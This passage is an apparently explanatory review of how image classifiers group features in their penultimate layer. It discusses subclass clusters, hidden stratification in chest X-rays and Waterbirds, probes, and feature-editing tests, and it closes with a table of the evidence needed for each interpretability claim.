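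They relabeled CIFAR-10 in two ways. In the coarse version, each label covered two visibly different classes: airplanes with dogs, automobiles with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. In the fine version, they split each class at random into two, giving 20 labels, so there was no consistent visible difference between the two halves of a class.

They trained ResNet-18 on the coarse labels and confirmed that NC1 and NC2 fell when calculated for the five labels. They then averaged the squared distance between the features of images from every pair of original classes. For classes i and j this average is

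D_ij = σ_i² + σ_j² + ‖μ_i − μ_j‖²,

where σ² is the variance within an original class and μ is its mean. For images of the same class it is 2σ_i². If airplanes and dogs collapsed to one point, the distances within and between them would be equally small. If the distance between them is greater than the average of the two distances within them, their means still differ.

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu drew these distances as a 10 × 10 map, with darker squares for shorter distances. The map would have one dark diagonal if only the original classes mattered, and two more dark lines parallel to it, for the merged pairs, if only the five labels mattered. They compared maps from epochs 20, 120, 240 and 350. The diagonal appeared first, as images of each original class drew together, and the lines for the merged pairs appeared later. At epoch 350 all three lines were visible, but the diagonal was darker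 than the other two, and it remained darker after 1,000 epochs.

The original classes therefore left a trace inside the collapsed groups. To find out how much information it held, the researchers used a procedure that combines clustering with a linear probe:

1. Take the features of the training images in each of the five merged classes and place them on a two-dimensional t-SNE map.
2. Use k-means to divide each map into two clusters, which gives ten clusters in all.
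3. Train a linear classifier on the full features, using the clusters as labels.
4. Try every way of matching the clusters to the ten original classes and report the highest accuracy on the original test set.

The ResNet-18's training labels never distinguished airplanes from dogs, yet the resulting accuracy was above 93%, close to that of the same network trained on all ten labels.

Choosing the best matching cannot explain such high accuracy. If the two clusters in each merged class were unrelated to the original classes, about half the test images would be classified correctly, and choosing the better of the two matchings would typically add only about one percentage point. The procedure relied on knowing that each label covered two classes, so a researcher looking for unknown subclasses would have to estimate how many each label contains.

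Clustering on a t-SNE map is a more serious limitation, because t-SNE can exaggerate gaps. Exaggeration alone could not put airplanes on one side of a gap and dogs on the other, so the features do contain class information. But the result does not show that the features form two well-separated clusters in the original 512-dimensional space. Running k-means directly on those features would be a better test. Airplanes and dogs also often differ in background colour, so an untrained network might separate them too, and should go through the same procedure for comparison.

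With the random split, the features gathered into ten groups early in training, although the network had 20 labels to fit. By the end, the two halves of each original class had moved apart but were still closer to each other than to other classes. The early groups must reflect the images, because the labels treat the two halves as different classes.

The training loss roughly indicates when this kind of memorization begins. If a network recognizes frogs perfectly but has not memorized which half each photograph belongs to, its best prediction is a probability of 0.5 for each label, which gives an average loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. A lower average requires memorizing some individual training images. No network can reliably choose the correct half for new images.

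The finer grouping depends on the network and on which classes share a label. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu found it in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, and it was clearer with some learning rates and strengths of weight decay than with others. In a ResNet-18 trained on the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100, bicycles and motorcycles remained mixed but were separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters were also mixed. Random superclasses gave clearer subgroups, as in the shuffled hierarchies of Nguyen and Kornblith.

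A theorem in the same work supports the idea that images can create groups within a label. It assumes that the data come from four well-separated normal distributions and that each label covers two of them. After a particular number of gradient steps, a network with one hidden layer gives points from the same distribution much more similar features than points that share only a label. The proof requires the number of examples to be far below the cube root of the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 input dimensions, that cube root is about 15. The theorem also covers only one stage of training, so it cannot explain why the subgroups last for 1,000 epochs.

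### Subclasses that training did not ask for

Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2021), in *Intraclass clustering*, asked whether finer groups are related to how well a network classifies new images. They trained 528 networks with different learning rates, batch sizes, optimizers, weight decay strengths, dropout rates, augmentation settings, widths and depths. Most fitted nearly all their training images, but test accuracy varied widely.

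Two of their measures used the subclasses of CIFAR-100 in networks trained only on its superclasses. One was the silhouette of each subclass within its superclass. The other found the units that best separated a subclass from the rest of its superclass, using

(μ_sub − μ_rest) / (σ_sub + σ_rest),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a unit's output before the ReLU step. The remaining two measures needed no subclass labels. They compared the variation within a class with the variation over the whole dataset, on the assumption that a network that distinguishes subgroups will give a class more varied features.

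The researchers ranked networks by each measure and by performance on new images, then compared the two rankings. They used Kendall's coefficient, the share of pairs of networks ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders. A coefficient of 0.7 means that about 85% of pairs agree. They changed one training setting at a time and averaged the results. For comparison, they included four measures of sharpness, a network's sensitivity to small changes in its weights.

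| Networks and labels | Intraclass clustering | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| ResNets, 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100 | 0.70 to 0.73 | 0.37 to 0.47 |
| ResNets, 100 classes of CIFAR-100 | 0.76 to 0.82 | 0.33 to 0.48 |
| VGG networks, CIFAR-10 | 0.70 to 0.84 | 0.40 to 0.68 |

Networks that distinguished more within a class tended to do better on new images, but this correlation does not establish that the subgroups themselves improve accuracy. Data augmentation had a coefficient of 1.0 for every intraclass measure, and it could raise test accuracy and within-class variation separately.

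The differences between good and poor networks arose mainly early in training. The measures rose most when training accuracy rose, in the first few epochs and again after a cut in the learning rate at epoch 150. This early timing is consistent with the coarse-label experiment, where the original classes also appeared early.

The two variance measures dropped sharply in the penultimate layer, as expected under collapse, but the two subclass measures did not. Shrinking all the features of a superclass by the same factor lowers its share of the total variation without changing which subclasses are close together. So a subclass can remain distinguishable even when little variation is left.

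In one network with 82.3% test accuracy on the superclasses, a single unit gradually came to separate rockets from the other vehicles in their superclass. Few subclasses had a unit this selective. The effect was weaker for rays, the fish that ranked in the middle.

Carbonnelle (2022), in *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior*, proposed a mechanism after training fully connected networks on artificial data with known clusters. Within a class, training raised a unit's response to the clusters that already activated it most and lowered its response to those that activated it least. The unit could end up separating two clusters with the same label more strongly than two with different labels. It is less certain whether the same process produces a "rocket" unit in a large convolutional network.

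### Clusters without any class labels

Self-supervised training uses no class labels. In *Reverse Engineering Self-Supervised Learning*, Ben-Shaul, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained residual networks on CIFAR-100 for 1,000 epochs, mainly with a method called VICReg. The invariance term in its loss pulls together the features of two altered copies of the same photograph. Two other terms keep the features varied and uncorrelated, so that the network cannot give every image the same output.

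The researchers then assigned each training image to the nearest class mean. Accuracy was close to 100% when each class consisted of altered copies of a single photograph. It was about 41% for the 100 real classes, compared with 1% for guessing. The copies of each photograph clustered early, but clustering by real class kept improving throughout training. Over the same period, the invariance term changed little while the other two terms improved. This suggests that keeping the features varied helps classes to form, although the researchers could not explain why the clusters match human categories.

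A supervised network reached 100% on the same training images, but it grouped new images less well. On test images, the self-supervised network did slightly better than a supervised one trained without augmentation. Augmentation greatly improved the supervised network's test result, so it may also explain part of the self-supervised network's advantage.

Ben-Shaul and colleagues also checked whether the features matched real categories better than arbitrary ones. They trained linear probes to predict the labels that a separate classifier assigned at different points in its training. An untrained classifier assigns labels that depend on the image but are otherwise arbitrary, and its later labels are closer to the real classes. As self-supervised training continued, probes improved much more on the realistic labels than on the arbitrary ones. The CDNV also fell for real classes relative to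 arbitrary ones, entirely because the class means moved apart. The relative variance within classes stayed about the same, whereas in neural collapse it shrinks.

These clusters depend on both the pixels and the alterations people choose, because each alteration trains the network to ignore certain differences. Training with different alterations would show which clusters depend on that choice.

The table lists the controls in the order in which a researcher might run them.

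| Control | Outcome | Reading it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Give training images random labels | Wide networks collapse by label | Tight training clusters can be pure memorization |
| Measure held-out images | They group by class but vary more than training images | The grouping uses image content, while some of the tightness comes from fitting the training set |
| Merge pairs of classes under one label | Original classes appear first and remain detectable inside the merged groups, though not in VGG | Images can shape features in ways the labels do not require |
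| Split each class at random | Ten groups form first, then the halves separate | Early groups follow the images, and the later split is memorization |
| Look for known subclasses within a label | Networks with clearer subclasses tend to do better on new images | Differences within a class may be useful, but the evidence is correlational |
| Train without class labels | Loose groups match real classes | Images and the chosen alterations can produce class structure without labels |

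## What clusters and probes do not show about what the network uses

A cluster of held-out frog photographs does not establish that the network has learned what a frog is. The photographs may cluster because of the ponds behind the frogs, and the network may not use the property they share to choose its answer.

### Clusters that follow an accompanying cue

The earlier case of collapsed lungs and chest drains, the usual treatment, comes from *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019), which examined a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the test images by whether they showed one:

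| Collapsed lungs in the test set | AUC | Share of positive predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| With a drain (80%) | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a drain (20%) | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the network scores a random image with the condition higher than a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The overall AUC of 0.87 did not show that the network did worse on patients whose collapsed lung was untreated. These patients most needed a diagnosis, because an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal. The researchers call this problem hidden stratification, which means that a class contains unlabelled subgroups on which the network performs very differently.

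They then applied k-means to the features of the collapsed-lung images. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in a cluster with many errors and 84% of those in a cluster with few. Clustering could therefore have pointed to the problem, although the radiologist found it first.

The same procedure failed on X-rays of bones and joints. The network's AUC was 0.98 for images with metal hardware and 0.76 for those with degenerative joint disease, but the high-error and low-error clusters contained similar shares of images with hardware (29% and 26%) and with joint disease (12% and 8%). Finding no suspicious clusters is therefore only weak evidence that a network has no such gaps in performance.

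Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, looked for hidden subgroups in several datasets by clustering the penultimate-layer features within each class. One dataset, Waterbirds, combines pictures of birds with separate pictures of backgrounds, and 95% of its water birds are on water and 95% of its land birds on land. The network's only task is to tell the two kinds of bird apart. In every training run, the researchers found a cluster that matched each of these subgroups at least this well:

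| Subgroup | Share of its class | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water birds on land | 5% | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Land birds on water | 5% | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Men among blond faces | 6% | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Harmless skin lesions with no coloured patch in the picture | 48% | 0.99 | 0.59 |

Precision is the share of the cluster that belongs to the subgroup, and recall is the share of the subgroup that is in the cluster. A single cluster held at least 91% of the water birds on land, but up to 80% of its images could be of something else. Someone looking through a few of the cluster's images might not notice what was unusual about it.

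Accuracy differed widely between these subgroups. The network classified 97.3% of Waterbirds images correctly overall but only 63.3% for the worst combination of bird and background. When the task was to classify faces as blond or non-blond, accuracy was 95.7% overall and 40.3% for the worst subgroup. When Sohoni and colleagues trained a new network to do well on its worst cluster, accuracy on the worst Waterbirds combination rose to 76.2%, so even imprecise clusters can be useful.

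A later study, *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray*, excluded images with drains and reported AUCs above 0.94, which suggests that a network can detect collapsed lungs without drains as a cue. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that patient records often lack the information needed to define the relevant subgroups. Clustering does not need such records, but *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) warns that training tends to make networks discard irrelevant differences between images, such as how a scanner recorded them. Those differences could cause errors without producing a cluster.

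### Information that the head does not use

A probe can find information in the features that has little or no influence on the network's answer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. On test images that broke this rule, accuracy for the worst combination of bird and background was 38.4%. On images with a plain grey background, the same network reached 94%, compared with 94.7% for a network trained on balanced backgrounds. The features contained enough information to recognize the birds, but the background outweighed it.

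This network had already trained on ImageNet and may have learned about birds there. In another experiment, the researchers joined two small pictures, one above the other. The top half was a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half was from a pair that is harder to tell apart: 7 or 9, coat or dress, car or truck. The two halves always agreed during training. When they disagreed at test time, a ResNet-20 followed the top half, and its accuracy on the worst group was 0%. A new linear classifier on the same features could still identify the bottom half with high accuracy when it was a digit or a piece of clothing. It was less successful with cars and trucks, so a network does not always keep the information it could have used.

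*Complexity Matters* (2024) reports that retraining the head helps mainly by reducing the weight on units that respond to the accompanying cue. Training also leaves plenty of information that the task does not need, and probes can find it. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) describes earlier experiments in which training strengthened task-relevant properties but only partly suppressed the others.

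In ResNet-18, the differences between the ten classifier vectors span at most nine of the 512 feature dimensions, so changes along the other 503 or more cannot affect the probabilities. A probe can use all 512, so it could decode the background colour perfectly from directions that don't affect the prediction.

When a network learns classes in stages, the earlier classes can remain partly separable after the output has largely failed on them. In *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) trained a ResNet on CIFAR-100 in four stages of 25 classes, with an added layer of ten units before the head. In the later stages, the network also trained on a stored 5% of the earlier images. By the end, accuracy on the earlier classes had dropped by 52.3 percentage points at the output but by only 26.2 points for a linear probe.

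"Features stay" overstates the result, because the probe still lost half as much accuracy as the output. Part of the gap may also come from training data, since the probe trained on all the images, whereas the head had only a small stored sample of the old ones in the later stages. The stored images also make the head's task harder because their features collapse tightly onto their class means. Many different boundaries therefore separate them perfectly, but most of those boundaries fit the remaining images of the old classes less well.

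Lanzillotta and colleagues also analysed training in which the network never sees the old images again. Under neural collapse, the head's weights line up with the means of the current classes. The old classes' means become perpendicular to those weights, so only weight decay can remove them. With the study's learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0001, the old means would take about 100,000 steps to shrink to 37% of their length. A probe could detect the old classes for much of that time, even though the head could not use the information.

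### Testing use by editing the features

To test whether the head uses a property, one can change the property in the features and see whether the output changes:

1. Find a direction v of length 1 that represents the property, using one set of images. For example, subtract the mean features of frogs on other backgrounds from those of frogs on grass.
2. On new images, remove the component along v, measured from the overall mean μ: h′ = h − [(h − μ)·v] v.
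3. Pass h′ through the unchanged head and record the scores, the probabilities and the accuracy for each class.
4. Repeat the test with control directions.

Alternatively, one can add a multiple of v to test whether increasing the property changes the answer. For a class component, v can be the direction from the overall mean to the class mean.

*Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026) removes components around the mean in this way while keeping the network and the readouts fixed. When relating damage to geometry, it includes only readouts that did better than a constant guess before the edit, since an edit cannot damage a readout that never worked. The replacement value also matters. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), setting a unit to its average value did more damage than setting it to zero.

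The control edits should be as large as the edit being tested. In a study of language models, *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), the learned direction carried between 1.63% and 4.82% of the variance, while random directions averaged between 0.049% and 0.259%. Removing a random direction is therefore a much smaller edit. A fairer control moves each image by the same distance along a random direction u:

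h′ = h − [(h − μ)·v] u.

Even this control is too easy to beat at the penultimate layer of ResNet-18. Only nine of the 512 dimensions affect the probabilities, so a random step of length 1 moves only about 0.13 within those nine. Almost any direction related to the classes would change the probabilities more. Random directions within the nine dimensions are a stricter control. A direction can also be learned from shuffled labels, as the language-model study also did.

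The effects of ablation should be recorded separately for each class. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing single units reduced accuracy on particular classes more than removing random directions did, but the difference in overall accuracy was small.

Cluster quality is a poor guide to how much accuracy a class loses when parts of the network are removed. In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020), two classes were equally well separated in a map of the data, but removing parts of the network reduced accuracy most for one and least for the other. The second class may have lost less because the network represented it more redundantly.

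### A bird feeder classified as a hummingbird

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, used this kind of edit on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For each class, they multiplied every penultimate-layer feature by the head's weight for that class, so that the results added up to the class score, apart from a constant. They then applied PCA to the training images of the class. This splits the score into contributions:

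score(x) = α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + constant.

A component's contribution α is the image's position along it multiplied by the sum of the component's entries. If the entries add up to zero, the component contributes nothing to the score, however much the images vary along it.

For the class "hummingbird", one component corresponded to bird feeders, which were fully visible in about 15% of the training images and partly visible in another 15%. The researchers then collected real photographs of feeders without hummingbirds that four classifiers all labelled "hummingbird". Some of these photographs showed bees on the feeder, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. They checked all 1,000 classes and found 322 such components in 233 of them.

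Their edit removes a component's contribution whenever it is positive. Suppose a photograph of a bee on a feeder has a bee score of 5 and a hummingbird score of 6, of which 3 comes from the feeder component. Removing that contribution lowers the hummingbird score to 3, so the prediction changes to "bee".

Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 images for each of 100 components, all showing the accompanying object without the class, and measured how well the class probability separated them from real images of the class. The AUC rose from 0.630 to 0.763 after the edit, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 57.4% to 56.8%. The contributions therefore affected the network's outputs, but the network could classify nearly as accurately without them. The effect was smaller in ConvNeXt-L, a more accurate network, where the AUC rose from 0.803 to 0.819.

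The size of the problem in ordinary use is less clear, because the researchers chose images that had large contributions from the component and that at least two of four classifiers got wrong. Removing equally large contributions from other components of the same class would show how specific the improvement is to this component.

### Why large edits can mislead

Suppose the frog score minus the truck score is 3 × shape + 1 × grass, and that grass varies between −1 and 1 in real images. For an image with shape 2 and grass 1, the difference is 7. Removing grass leaves 6, and the prediction stays "frog". Changing grass to −7 gives −1, and the prediction becomes "truck". This edit makes grass look decisive, although no real background could change the prediction for this image.

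The same is true of almost any direction that affects the scores, because the head is linear and the effect grows in proportion to the edit. A large edit can also make some of ResNet-18's features negative, which no image can produce. It is safer to keep the edited features within the range that real images produce and to plot the effect against the size of the edit.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Representation biases* that a strong enough edit to one property can overwhelm the contributions of the others, so that the edited property seems to be the only one the network uses. In the example, setting grass to −7 outweighs the contribution of shape, even though shape's weight is three times as large.

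The opposite mistake is to look only at accuracy. Removing grass changed no prediction, but it lowered the score difference from 7 to 6, so the head was using grass.

### Properties that the network uses but clusters miss

Clusters and distances mainly reflect the properties that cause the most variation in the features, but a network can rely just as much on other properties. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small fully connected networks to output two properties of a list of 32 binary digits. The easy property was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks had a separate output for each property and learned to compute both perfectly on new examples.

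In the penultimate layer, the easy property explained more than 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy property, but no sign of the hard one. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network still classified the easy property perfectly but classified the hard one at chance. It needed at least four components to classify the hard property above chance.

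The trace ratio would be equally misleading. If the easy property accounted for exactly 50% of the variance and the hard one for 5%, the ratio would be 1 for the easy property and 19 for the hard one, although the network classifies both without error. The pseudoinverse version of NC1 should be less affected, because it leaves out variation in unrelated directions. A linear probe would find both properties, but the researcher would already have to know to look for the hard one.

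Lampinen and colleagues then shifted the features along the direction for each property. These shifts could reverse every answer about one property without changing any answer about the other, unless they were extremely large. The hard property needed smaller shifts, as one would expect if its two groups were closer together. It therefore fully affected the output despite its low variance.

Learning order explains part of the imbalance, since training on the hard property first narrowed the gap but did not close it. A complicated property also has more possible representations, which spreads its variance over more directions. Frequency matters too, since properties present in 10% of examples explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%.

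The pattern is less predictable in image networks. The researchers trained networks to report the colour, texture and shape of an object. In convolutional networks without a ResNet's skip connections, colour explained the most variance after the final pooling step. In ResNets, shape explained the most, although colour was still the easiest property to learn. With three objects in each image and a different set of questions, colour and texture explained more variance than shape in both kinds of network. The largest clusters in a ResNet-18 therefore may not reflect the simplest property.

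Comparisons between networks can mislead in the same way. Some networks trained on two hard properties looked more similar to networks trained on easy properties than to other networks trained on the same hard ones. Nguyen and Kornblith found that vision transformers formed less distinct subclass clusters than ResNets with similar performance, so a network with less distinct clusters does not necessarily classify worse.

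In their 2025 paper, Lampinen and colleagues argue that analysing features is still useful, because the properties that are easy to find affect the output and influence what a new classifier learns from the same features. The problem is claiming that this analysis gives a complete understanding. Ignoring variance altogether would not solve this, because many directions contain only noise. Lampinen and colleagues recommend treating a pattern as a representation of a property if one can reliably read the property from it and if changing the pattern changes the output as expected.

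### What the linear head guarantees

These objections are weaker at the penultimate layer than anywhere else in the network, because only a linear step follows. If two images have features h and h′, the difference between their scores for classes j and k can change by at most

‖w_j − w_k‖ ‖h − h′‖.

If the weight vectors for frog and deer are 2 apart and two images are 0.1 apart in the penultimate layer, the frog–deer score difference changes by at most 0.2 between the images, which changes the odds of frog over deer by at most 22%. Images in a tight enough cluster must therefore get nearly the same class probabilities. If images cluster in an earlier layer, the nonlinear layers after it could still separate them.

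Sohoni and colleagues point out that if two subgroups had identical distributions of features, the network would perform equally well on both. A gap in accuracy therefore means that the distributions differ. In the X-ray examples, the differences that caused errors must have left some trace in the features, even where k-means did not find it.

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) proves that several standard scores for the similarity of two networks' whole sets of features measure how well the best linear readouts from those networks agree, averaged over many possible tasks. A high score is therefore evidence about what a linear head could do with the features, but a particular head performs only one of those tasks.

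The geometry of the penultimate layer constrains the output. If NC3 holds, the head uses the same directions that separate the class means. But we cannot tell from the geometry what in the image produced the features. A hummingbird and a feeder can both produce features in the same region of feature space, and the head will then give similar outputs for both.

### Which evidence each claim needs

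The claims below run roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| The training images group by label | Class-separation measures well above the untrained baseline |
| New images of the class group together | The same measures on held-out images, in several training runs |
| The features contain information about a property | A probe that beats the untrained baseline and a control task on held-out images |
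| The head uses that information | Edits of realistic size that change the scores more than matched control edits do |
| The network relies on the object and not on an accompanying cue | Good accuracy when the two are separated, as in X-rays without drains or birds on unusual backgrounds, and few false alarms when only the cue is present |
| The network has learned the concept | All of the above, for every plausible cue and across varied images; new images could still overturn it |
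| The researcher has found everything the network uses | An account that predicts the network's answers under a wide range of conditions; clusters, probes and single edits cannot establish this |
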